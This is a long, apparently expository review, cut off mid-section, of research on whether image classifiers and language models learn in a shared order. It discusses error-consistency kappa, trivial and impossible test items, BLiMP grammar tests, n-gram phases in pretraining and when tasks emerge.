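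Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare convolutional networks with one another and with people, and called the result "error consistency". Some of their pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. Networks agreed with one another far more, with the highest value, 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. These networks had finished training, so studying learning order would require calculating kappa at many points during training.

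One would also have to match the networks' accuracies at each point, because a difference in accuracy can lower kappa even when the networks share a learning order. Suppose one network is right on 90% of the pictures and another is right on 60%, and the stronger network gets every picture right that the weaker one does. A shared order predicts this nested pattern, but the two networks agree on only 70% of the pictures. They would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. If one network makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other's accuracy.

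Pliushch and colleagues object that kappa compares only two networks at a time and is misleadingly low when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. For example, two networks with 99% accuracy that agree on 99% of the pictures have a kappa of about 0.49. That value is defensible, since they share only half their errors, but it depends on the very few pictures they get wrong. An alternative called PABAK avoids the problem by rescaling the observed agreement without regard to accuracy. As a result, it gives two independent networks with 90% accuracy a score of 0.64, so it can't rule out chance agreement.

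Small test sets make kappa much noisier. Klein and colleagues estimate this noise by repeatedly drawing pictures at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time (bootstrapping). Even with 400 pictures, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed published comparisons, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

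Kappa also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out. Its version of kappa for language models compares the probabilities that two models assign to every answer option. By this measure, more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures agreement only on questions that both models get wrong. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 42% of these questions in one collection of test results and 60% in another, roughly double the baselines or more.

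### Trivial and impossible pictures

These baselines treat all pictures as equally hard. If some are easier than others, even networks that have nothing else in common will agree more than chance predicts. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows how far difficulty alone can explain this agreement. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. The finished networks classified each picture correctly at its own rate, almost independently of the other pictures. For example, they got one test picture right in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both would be right in 21.97% of the runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

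This did not hold for short runs. After four epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.56 percentage points, compared with the 0.22 expected if each picture's result were an independent coin flip. Partway through training, some runs are therefore ahead of others on many pictures at once.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found a similar split in 15 language models that estimated numerical quantities. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, the study found almost no correlation between that model's separate answers to the question. But different models' average errors correlated at 0.83 across questions, and still at 0.60 to 0.69 after correcting for a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

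Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, turn shared difficulty into an objection. They argue that common test sets contain so many pictures that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, that networks look alike even when they work differently. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, changing such things as the starting weights, the training algorithm or the architecture. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed. They then counted how many of the 50,000 validation pictures were "trivial" or "impossible" for the whole group, and repeated the count for 11 very different models, including vision transformers and a network that sees only small patches:

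| | Trivial | Impossible | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| 13 independent networks, equally hard pictures | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% |

The last row is calculated from the ResNet-18 variants' average accuracy of 69%. For the 11 models, the study uses a looser rule, describing pictures as trivial or impossible when all models "except one" were right or wrong. Meding and colleagues also simulated two curves of gradually declining difficulty, but these could not reproduce the counts either. Only a distribution with many very easy and many very hard pictures came close. The pattern also appears in recent language models. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, 45% of the questions were answered correctly by all six models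 and 8% by none.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible pictures, kappa fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They conclude that the extreme pictures had hidden differences in the networks' decision rules. A simple calculation supports much of this conclusion. The ResNet-18 variants were right on about 56% of the in-between pictures. If each variant had been right on these pictures at random at that rate, independently of the others, kappa over the full set would still have been 0.57. However, an overall kappa of 0.7 requires some agreement beyond chance on the in-between pictures, with a kappa there of roughly 0.3.

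The removal itself also lowers kappa. With only two networks, it would delete every picture on which they agree. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that with many networks, any two can still agree on the pictures that remain, but this only reduces the effect. Choosing the pictures with one set of networks and calculating kappa on another would be a cleaner test.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

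Wrong labels alone can create agreement. If someone labels a picture of a hamster "tree", every network that recognises the hamster counts as wrong, and the picture looks impossible to classify. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Meding and colleagues cite a figure of about 6% for the ImageNet validation set.

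Mislabeled pictures, at 6%, are too few to explain the pattern. Even if all of them were among the 14.3% of pictures that are impossible, more than half of the impossible pictures would remain, and wrong labels cannot explain why nearly half the pictures are trivial. Meding and colleagues conclude that label errors amplify the division but do not cause it. Fortuna and Bertalanič reached a similar result for their estimation questions. They flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

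Meding and colleagues checked whether ambiguous labels could instead explain the in-between pictures, since networks might split over a photograph that fits two labels. They used a study in which five people reviewed each suspected label error. The reviewers disagreed about 9% of the in-between pictures, close to the 8.8% for the whole validation set. In a separate experiment, four people all agreed on 85% of 607 in-between pictures.

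### Order within the groups

Meding and colleagues object to inferring that networks must work in the same way because they succeed on the same pictures. They do not dispute that networks learn in a similar order, meaning that pictures that are easy for one network are also easy for the rest.

Their counts do, however, make a high correlation between two learning orders less impressive. Imagine two networks that both learn the trivial pictures first, then the in-between ones, and never the impossible ones, but follow unrelated random orders within the first two groups. For a large test set, Spearman's correlation between their orders depends only on the groups' shares $p_i$:

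$$\rho \approx 1-\sum_i p_i^3 = 1-(0.482^3+0.375^3+0.143^3)\approx 0.83$$

Agreement on three broad groups is thus enough to produce a correlation of 0.83. Hacohen and colleagues report a only slightly higher correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, although the comparison is loose because they used Pearson's coefficient on accessibility scores. They also report 0.99 between two sets of ResNet-50 copies, which is harder to explain by agreement on broad groups alone. Calculating the correlation separately within each broad group would show how much the networks also agree on the order inside it.

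A count at the end of training cannot show whether the shared order is finer than three groups, because a picture learned in epoch 2 and one learned in epoch 80 both count as trivial. Hacohen and colleagues sorted CIFAR-100 pictures by accessibility into groups of 5% and recorded when each of 20 VGG-19 copies learned them for good. The learning epoch varied relatively little between copies, which is some evidence of a finer order. Individual pictures are less stable. In one ResNet-18 that Meding and colleagues followed, an average of 12% of classification decisions changed from one epoch to the next, even though accuracy usually changed very little.

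## Measuring the order in which language models learn grammar

Language models learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, which doesn't label sentences as grammatically correct or incorrect. Unlike image classifiers, they don't train on the kind of question that researchers later test them on. If they learn agreement before pronouns, that order is a by-product of learning to predict text. Choshen and colleagues tested whether separately trained language models share such an order.

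### The 67 grammar tests

The tests come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words to make the minimal pairs. The 67 tests fall into 12 categories, such as subject–verb agreement and quantifiers. The two sentences in a pair are the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, so a difference in probability should reflect the grammar. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but the oddity affects both sentences in the pair.

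To check the tests, twenty people each chose the better sentence in five pairs per test. The majority picked the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and a single person did so 88.6% of the time. These are four of the tests, with the share of pairs that two models and people got right:

| Test | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | Craig explored that grocery store. | Craig explored that grocery stores. | 88% | 100% | 96% |
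| Principle A case 1 | Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne. | Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne. | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Principle A reconstruction | It's herself who Karen criticized. | It's herself who criticized Karen. | 40% | 37% | 78% |
| "Ever" in questions | Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should ever grin. | 1% | 67% | 98% |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences in a large body of text. GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that computes how each word relates to the words before it. Across all 67 tests, the 5-gram model scored 61.2% and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. The 5-gram model scored 1% on "ever", far worse than guessing, because it almost always gave the wrong sentence a higher probability.

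Later models have closed much of the gap with people. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of published results, finds that the best transformer matches or exceeds people in 7 of the 11 categories it compares.

### Comparing models at equal perplexity

In symbols, with $p$ standing for a test, the performance vector of a language model $L$ at moment $t$ of its training is

$$\mathrm{pv}(L_t) = \big[\,\mathrm{acc}(L_t, p)\,\big]_{p \,\in\, \text{BLiMP}} \in \mathbb{R}^{67}$$

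Two models can have highly correlated performance vectors even if one is better than the other. If one scores ten points higher on every test, the correlation is still 1.

Large and small language models learn at different speeds, just as image classifiers of different architectures do. Choshen and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes at equal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

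$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives three successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would reach 1.

Perplexity is comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, because it is based on an average over tokens. A model that splits "unhappy" into two tokens makes two easier predictions instead of one harder one. TransformerXL, a transformer with a memory for earlier passages, has its own vocabulary, so the team could compare its curves with GPT-2's only by eye.

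### Seeds, sizes and training texts

The team trained four copies of GPT2-tiny, a small 4-layer model, with different seeds, as well as one 12-layer GPT2-small and two sizes of TransformerXL. These models learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion words in total. Three more copies of GPT2-tiny learned from web pages, film subtitles and news.

Before training, the performance vectors of the GPT2-tiny copies were uncorrelated. After 10,000 steps, when the models still predicted text poorly, the correlation was already very high, and it stayed high. Changing the training text lowered the correlation more than changing the seed did, but the difference shrank as training went on. The correlation between GPT2-tiny and GPT2-small was above 0.9 at equal perplexity.

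The models also tend to learn the same sentence pairs first within a single test. Choshen and colleagues measured this agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two models, and found an average of 0.83. The two tests with the lowest agreement had values between 0.5 and 0.6.

Correlations with finished models trained by other people were lower, at 0.6 to 0.8. GPT2-tiny resembled an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, more than it resembled TransformerXL. It was least similar to GPT2-large (774 million parameters), even though the two have the same architecture. The LSTM and TransformerXL had trained on Wikipedia and GPT-2 on web pages, but this difference does not seem to explain the ranking, because GPT-2 was still the least similar when the team retrained GPT2-tiny on a replica of GPT-2's web text.

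The correlation between the networks' accuracy and people's accuracy rose during training but levelled off below 0.5. The networks are more similar to one another than to people in which tests are hard for them.

### One dimension of learning

Choshen and colleagues propose that a model's average accuracy nearly determines its accuracy on each test, so models differ mainly in how far they have moved along a single path. They call this "one dimension of learning". If they are right, a small model could help forecast what grammar a larger one will have learned when it reaches a given average accuracy.

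To test whether the models follow a shared path, they correlated the performance vector of a saved GPT2-small checkpoint with those of GPT2-tiny throughout training. If the path is shared and the checkpoint averages 60%, for example, the correlation should rise until GPT2-tiny also averages 60%, then fall. For several checkpoints, the correlation peaked close to the matching average, at over 0.9. With other teams' finished models, the peaks were lower but still near the point of equal accuracy.

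As a control, the team compared GPT2-tiny with two 5-gram models, one trained on the same Wikipedia and book text and the other on news. The correlation between GPT2-tiny and a 5-gram model was neither high nor at its peak when their average accuracy was equal. Two models can therefore have the same average on BLiMP but succeed on different tests, so the correlation peaks between neural networks don't follow automatically from how the tests are built.

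The experiment covers only a short stretch of learning, because GPT2-tiny never averaged more than 67%, about six points above the published 5-gram model. Conclusions about learning beyond that level depend on the weaker correlations with finished models. There was also only one GPT2-small run, so the experiment can't show how much the peak varies between runs of that size.

### From word frequency to wider structure

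To find out what the models rely on at each point in training, Choshen and colleagues compared GPT2-tiny with simpler predictors whose methods are known. The simplest is a unigram model, which scores a sentence only by how common its words are. The n-gram models also use the order of the last few words. Two altered copies of GPT2-tiny ignore word order. One averages over all preceding words, and the other over only the last five.

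At first, GPT2-tiny correlated strongly with the unigram model, but only briefly. The two copies that ignore order then matched it better than the n-gram models did, which suggests that it used nearby words but made little use of their order. Later the n-gram models matched it better than those two copies, and the bigram model, which looks back one word, was the closest of the n-gram models. The correlations with all the short-sequence models peaked early and then declined. The five-word copy also came to match GPT2-tiny less well than the copy that sees all preceding words, so GPT2-tiny apparently used more distant context.

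As with image classifiers, language models can succeed on the same tests while working in different ways. The stages were also less clear in TransformerXL, where the fit of the copies that ignore order never dropped. The team's explanation was that the model had reached only an early stage of learning.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found more direct evidence by designing sentences on which different shortcuts give different answers. They tested Pythia models of several sizes, with ten seeds each, on the agreement between subject and verb when another noun stands between them. The table shows what two shortcuts would predict:

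| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | More frequent verb | Verb matching the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike | is | is (right) | is (right) |
| The athlete near the bikes | is | is (right) | are (wrong) |
| The athletes near the bike | are | is (wrong) | is (wrong) |
| The athletes near the bikes | are | is (wrong) | are (right) |

At first, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to follow the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences like the fourth and dropped on sentences like the second. After that, it improved on all four kinds of sentence. Each shortcut is right half the time, so switching from one to the other need not change average accuracy. The average improved little until steps 256 to 512.

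These phases match the beginning of the sequence that Choshen and colleagues inferred. They recur across seeds with some variation, and are less stable in the smallest models. The study covers only one rule of English. Michaelov and Arnett also leave open whether the models pass through strict n-gram stages or just learn to use longer and longer contexts. Studies of word prediction have pursued this question in larger models.

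### Curves that stay flat or fall

Choshen and colleagues used automatic clustering to sort GPT2-tiny's 67 learning curves into ten groups by shape. In some groups accuracy climbed steadily, and in some it was nearly perfect from the start. In others it stayed near 50%, or dropped almost to 0 as training went on. This variety makes a shared order harder to describe than it would be if accuracy on every test rose from 50% to nearly 100%, each at its own time.

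The groups only partly matched linguists' categories. Scores on tests of morphology, the forms that words take, mostly rose together and reached a median accuracy of 85%. Scores on tests that combine syntax and meaning mostly stayed near chance, and tests of pure syntax or pure meaning had no typical learning curve. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also finds that models learn word forms early. In that study, Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters usually started learning word forms by about 100 million tokens, before they started learning meaning.

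"Principle A case 1" is one of the tests on which Choshen and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply early in training. In English, a reflexive such as "herself" can't be the subject of a clause, so "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne" is wrong. A model can get every pair right without learning this rule if it always gives "she" or "he" a higher probability than "herself" or "himself". An n-gram model can easily do this, as can a network that still behaves like one. When the network starts using other cues, it loses this shortcut before it has learned an equally reliable replacement. The loss may be temporary, since the fully trained GPT-2 in BLiMP scores 96% on this test.

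The decline lasts on other tests. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) tracked accuracy on all 67 tests while a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. On "principle A reconstruction", accuracy rose early and then gradually fell well below chance. The four models in the original BLiMP study had scored 37% to 46% on the same test.

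When language models learn Chinese, their accuracy on some kinds of grammar falls slightly before it rises. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found this in at least four of its 15 test categories, using 118 tests and 705 checkpoints from models of five sizes, trained on Chinese books with three seeds each. One test covers the word for "any", which cannot be the subject of a certain kind of question. Early in training, the models gave a higher probability to the phrase "any man" than to "that man", although "any man" was wrong in that sentence. The probabilities of the subject and of the rest of the sentence did not both favour the correct version until around 100 million tokens. The paper suggests that models learn what is likely within a phrase before they learn what the whole sentence requires. Its curves are averages over 15 models, so they don't show how closely individual runs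 agree.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, likewise found that learning curves differ from one grammatical phenomenon to another. Irregular curves are a problem for any method that gives each test a single learning date. If accuracy starts at 95%, falls to 60% and recovers, a method that uses the first checkpoint above 80% will date learning to the start of training, when the model is using a shortcut. Performance vectors avoid this problem because they record accuracy at every checkpoint. However, they also count a shared decline in accuracy as agreement, so a high correlation can reflect shared mistakes as well as shared learning.

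### How far shared extremes explain the correlations

The unigram model's scores show a weakness in the evidence. The model uses no context, yet it scored 100% on seven tests, 98.1% on another and 0% on eight. Word frequency determines the answer on these sixteen tests, so two models that had learned only which words are common would agree on all of them. Extreme scores also weigh heavily in Pearson's correlation.

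A calculation with invented numbers shows how heavily. Suppose two models both score 100% on eight tests and 0% on another eight. Their scores on the other 51 tests are unrelated and vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation over all 67 tests is then

$$r = \frac{16 \times 0.5^2}{16 \times 0.5^2 + 51 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{4}{6.04} \approx 0.66.$$

This is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that Choshen and colleagues report for finished models. They remark that Spearman's coefficient leads to similar conclusions, but the concern remains because that coefficient reduces the effect only to about 0.56. A correlation of 0.9 is harder to produce this way, because with the same sixteen extremes, the scores on the other 51 tests would need a correlation of about 0.7.

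The real effect is probably smaller, because GPT2-tiny's results soon differ from the unigram model's. From the start, GPT2-tiny did well on six of the eight tests that the unigram model solves, but also on four of the eight on which the unigram model scores 0%. It scored 0% on only three of the second eight, and its accuracy on those three later rose. If two models shared only these six successes and three failures, the correlation in the example would be about 0.49.

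The comparison with 5-gram models only partly answers the objection. It shows that two models with equal average scores on BLiMP don't necessarily correlate highly. But the published 5-gram model has few scores near 0% or 100%, so it couldn't have shared most of the extreme scores. The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, since Choshen and colleagues elsewhere describe GPT2-tiny's correlation with n-gram models as high throughout training. The clearest difference is that the correlation with the 5-gram models doesn't peak where the averages match. Recalculating the correlations without the sixteen tests would be a more direct check.

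Agreement on single pairs is better evidence. When every model gets a test entirely right or entirely wrong, chance agreement on that test is already 100%, so the test adds nothing to the within-test kappa. A kappa of 0.83 therefore has to come from tests that the models get partly right.

The shared training text may explain some of this agreement. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, identified the phrase in each BLiMP pair that carries the grammatical contrast and searched for it in their models' training text. They tracked a 60-million-parameter model, trained with three seeds, over the first 2,000 steps. On five tests, accuracy reached 80% earlier for pairs whose phrase appeared word for word in the training text than for the others. Randomly dividing the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced a delay that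 long. A sixth test showed no delay.

Models trained on the same text may learn the same pairs first because they encounter the same phrases. Choshen and colleagues calculated kappa for models trained on the same Wikipedia and book text. Repeating this with models trained on different texts would show how much of the agreement remains.

### A larger test, and a comparison with children

Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, repeated the experiment with far more seeds. They trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of sentence pairs, including all of BLiMP. For each set, they recorded the acquisition time, which is the number of steps a model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and then ranked the sets by this time.

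The rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models, higher than any average the team got by shuffling the rankings 1,000 times. This is strong evidence of a shared order across seeds, because it compares single runs rather than averages over many runs. The correlation also depends less on tests that always rank very early or very late, because the analysis covers only the 64 tests on which every model ended up above chance. However, a test that word frequency solves immediately would still rank early in every model.

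The team divided the 64 tests into early, middle and late groups, but the models were already improving on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps. The order therefore reflects how long each skill took to develop rather than when it began.

Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months, whose speech other researchers had recorded at home. The children used simple sentences first, then questions such as "What sound does a cow make?", and then relative clauses, as in "The boy that I saw sang". The team matched each stage with a test of subject–verb agreement in that type of sentence. In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on these tests passed 55% in the same order as the children's stages.

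Three items can come in six orders, so random orders would match the children's in about eight of 48 models. The excess over eight shows that the models agree with one another. It is much weaker evidence of a link to children's learning, because all 48 models had the same architecture and training text, which makes them nearly a single observation. A shared order unrelated to the children's would still have a one in six chance of matching it.

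The match also depends on how one defines learning. By the 90% rule, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills the models acquired rather than the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that the rule misjudges when a skill was learned if final accuracy on its test is low, because a small random fluctuation can push accuracy past 90% of that final value. The models' success on relative clauses was also shallow. They never rose above chance when the noun next to the verb differed in number from the subject. The full GPT-2, trained on far more text, got over 75% of such sentences right.

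The children and models also faced different tasks. The children had to produce a construction in conversation, while the models only had to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites the objection that minimal pairs hold models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart.

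### Child-sized corpora, second languages and longer training

A child hears far fewer words than a typical language model is trained on, so researchers also train models on much smaller corpora. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits models to 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues reviewed this work and found that training on text resembling children's experience has mixed effects on grammar scores. They also question how childlike the training is, since most of the models they reviewed made 3 to 10 passes through the same text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. One winning entry used no speech directed at children. Models trained on these smaller corpora therefore don't necessarily learn grammar in an order closer to a child's.

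The text a model trains on before English can have a lasting effect on how well it learns English grammar. *Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on another language, such as German, Persian, Swedish or Basque, before introducing English, using text that represented speech sounds instead of spelling. On one test of English grammar, the gaps in accuracy between models with different first languages persisted throughout the rest of training. These gaps don't imply that the models learned grammar in different orders, since they could have learned it in the same order at different speeds. According to the paper, the average BLiMP score may also hide effects on particular kinds of grammar.

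How a model splits text also matters. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) compared models that read pieces of words with models that read single letters. Scores on recognising real words were highly correlated with scores on more than half of the BLiMP categories in the subword models, but the correlation was much weaker in the models that read letters. All the neural models that Choshen and colleagues trained read words or pieces of words, so their shared order may not extend to models that read letters.

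In long training runs, BLiMP measures only the early part of the order. *Logic Before Language* trained four models on about 100 billion tokens from different starting weights, three of which came from earlier training on formal material. All four models reached roughly 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens and barely improved afterwards. In *CxMP* (2026), the larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, levelled off at a similar score by around 50 billion tokens. Their scores on a separate test of what grammatical constructions mean continued to improve afterwards.

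## Tracking word prediction and skills through pretraining

Two larger studies followed what language models learn besides grammar. Michaelov and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to ordinary words, and Liu and colleagues recorded when models learned 91 tasks over up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. Both found strong agreement between models, but the amount of agreement in Liu and colleagues' study depends on how one defines when a task has been learned.

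### Word counts as a yardstick

The study by Michaelov and colleagues covers 1,418 checkpoints from 81 training runs. These include 55 runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and eight runs of GPT-2 models, which an earlier project trained on web text. The team trained the other 18 models itself, six each with the transformer, RWKV and Mamba architectures. Unlike transformers, RWKV and Mamba carry forward a fixed-size summary as they read a text from start to finish.

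The team took the beginnings of 77,999 sentences from web pages, none of which appeared in the models' training text. Each checkpoint gave a probability to the word that actually came next. The team then compared these probabilities with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting word sequences in the training text. For $n = 3$, one divides the number of times the three-word sequence occurs by the number of times its first two words occur. If the sequence never occurs, one uses a context that is one word shorter and multiplies the result by 0.4. With $c$ for a count and $h$ for the previous $n-1$ words,

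$$\hat p_n(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c(h,\,w)}{c(h)} & \text{if } c(h,\,w) > 0 \\[2ex] 0.4 \; \hat p_{n-1}(w) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose "drink warm" occurs 200 times and "drink warm milk" 50 times. The 3-gram probability of "milk" after "drink warm" is then 50/200, or 0.25. If "cats drink warm milk" never occurs, the 4-gram probability of "milk" after "cats drink warm" is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. A word's unigram probability ($n = 1$) is its frequency.

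### From frequent words to longer sequences

At each checkpoint, Michaelov and colleagues correlated the model's probabilities with the n-gram probabilities for every $n$ from 1 to 5. They used logarithms because the probabilities of common and rare words differ by factors of thousands. In all the models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by the correlation with 2-grams, then 3-grams, and so on. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in large models than in small ones.

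Chang, Tu and Bergen reported this succession in 2024 for five seeds of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The later study extended it to models of many sizes and to non-transformer architectures. The succession also agrees with the shift from word frequency to wider context that Choshen and colleagues inferred from grammar tests.

The n-gram measures overlap, since a frequent word often has a high 5-gram probability too. To separate them, the team fitted a regression, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that best reproduces the model's log-probability for a word $w$:

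$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_1 \log \hat p_1(w) + \beta_5 \log \hat p_5(w) + \beta_s \, \mathrm{sim}(w) + \text{constant}$$

The term $\mathrm{sim}(w)$ measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. The weights $\beta$ show how strongly the predictions follow each measure when the other two stay fixed. They change in three phases:

- In phase 1, the unigram weight rises steeply from about zero. The weight on similarity in meaning rises too, but the 5-gram weight dips slightly below zero.
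- In phase 2, the unigram weight falls and the 5-gram weight rises sharply.
- In phase 3, the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

The phases came in the same order in every model but not at the same time. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later. The amount of training text doesn't explain the timing either, because the models trained on web text usually reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they processed only a quarter as many tokens per step (about half a million).

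Some of this succession would appear in almost any model that improves gradually. Longer n-grams usually predict text better than short ones, so a model that gets better at prediction will tend to move towards them. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction task may be the largest, and perhaps the decisive, factor in shaping the phases.

### What the figures of 98% and 0.93 mean

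The study's best-known figure, that three simple measures explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, applies only to the end of phase 1, when the unigram weight peaks. The regression explained 86% to 98% of the variance at that point, depending on the model. A model at this stage has learned little more than which words are common, so a measure of word frequency can easily reproduce its predictions.

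The fit dropped sharply afterwards, most of all in the largest Pythia models, which by then outperformed smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Even in these models, the three measures still explained at least half of the variance. Word counts therefore describe the start of training much better than the period in which models acquire more useful abilities.

Among the 18 models that the team trained itself, log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures, at every step examined from step 80 onwards. By step 80 the models had been trained on only about 42 million tokens. The comparison matches models by step, which is a stricter test than matching them by perplexity.

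For each seed, the three architectures trained on the same text in the same order, so some of their agreement could come from the batches they had just processed. But models with different seeds, which had different starting weights and saw the text in a different order, also correlated at 0.93 or more. High agreement therefore does not require the same text order. All 18 models trained on one collection of web text, so this experiment cannot show what would happen with different text.

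The three measures alone cannot produce a correlation of 0.93 once the fit has dropped. Suppose they explain 70% of the variance in each of two models, weighted the same way in both. If the remaining 30% were unrelated, the models would correlate at 0.70. To reach 0.93, the remaining parts would have to correlate at about 0.77. Models therefore share much more than a tendency to predict common words and familiar sequences. Part of the rest comes from English itself, because some words are easier than others for any competent model to predict.

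These 18 models trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and none had more than 169 million parameters. The full Pythia runs use about 150 times as many tokens. The evidence across architectures therefore covers only the beginning of pretraining in small models.

### Dating the emergence of tasks

Word probabilities don't directly show what a model can do, so Liu and colleagues gave checkpoints tasks with one correct answer and accepted only exact matches. Each prompt included a few solved examples. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that skills emerge in a similar order across models, with simple skills emerging no later than the composite skills built from them. They also proposed that tasks with similar representations inside a model have similar learning curves, which would let researchers predict some curves in advance.

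The models came from three projects. The four OLMo models have 1 to 13 billion parameters. Amber and Crystal, from the LLM360 project, both have about 7 billion, but Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. The Pythia models have 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The study covers the first trillion tokens of training for OLMo and LLM360, and all 300 billion tokens for Pythia.

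Tasks emerged in broadly this order, from earliest to latest:

| Kind of task | Example of input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Changing the case of letters | b | B |
| Changing the form of a word | run | running |
| Translating | hello | bonjour |
| Multistep arithmetic | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |

Working out whom a pronoun refers to in a simple sentence also came early. Complex reasoning tasks came late or never emerged.

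With emergence defined as the first checkpoint above 80% accuracy, Spearman's correlation between two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. To see what such a value means, take two tasks at random and ask whether both models learned them in the same order. If the ranks behave like a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable form of the bell curve), the share of task pairs in the same order is

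$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.81 then means that about 81% of task pairs fall in the same order in both models, compared with 50% if the orders were unrelated. The two figures nearly match by coincidence, since a correlation of 0.50 gives 67%. The conversion is approximate because some tasks share a date.

Learning order was often more similar between models of similar size than between models from the same family. OLMo-2 1B's order had a correlation of 0.92 with that of Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on different data, but only 0.72 with that of OLMo-2 13B. The orders of Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, even though the two models were trained on different text.

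### Counts that do not match

The paper's text lists nine models, which form 36 pairs, but the mean of 0.81 comes from a table that also includes Pythia-2.8B, making ten models and 45 pairs. Leaving that model out raises the mean to 0.82, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The comparisons of different thresholds use the 36 pairs.

The number of tasks varies too. The stated total is 91 (53 simple and 38 composite), but pairs of models share between 93 and 107 tasks. The checkpoint spacing is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 20 billion tokens, but about 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With wider spacing, more tasks would be dated to the same checkpoint.

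### Fixed and relative thresholds

The result depends most on the definition of emergence. A fixed (or absolute) threshold sets the same accuracy for every model, such as 80%. A relative threshold sets a fraction of the best accuracy that a particular model ever reaches on the task. If $a(t)$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$, the two emergence times are

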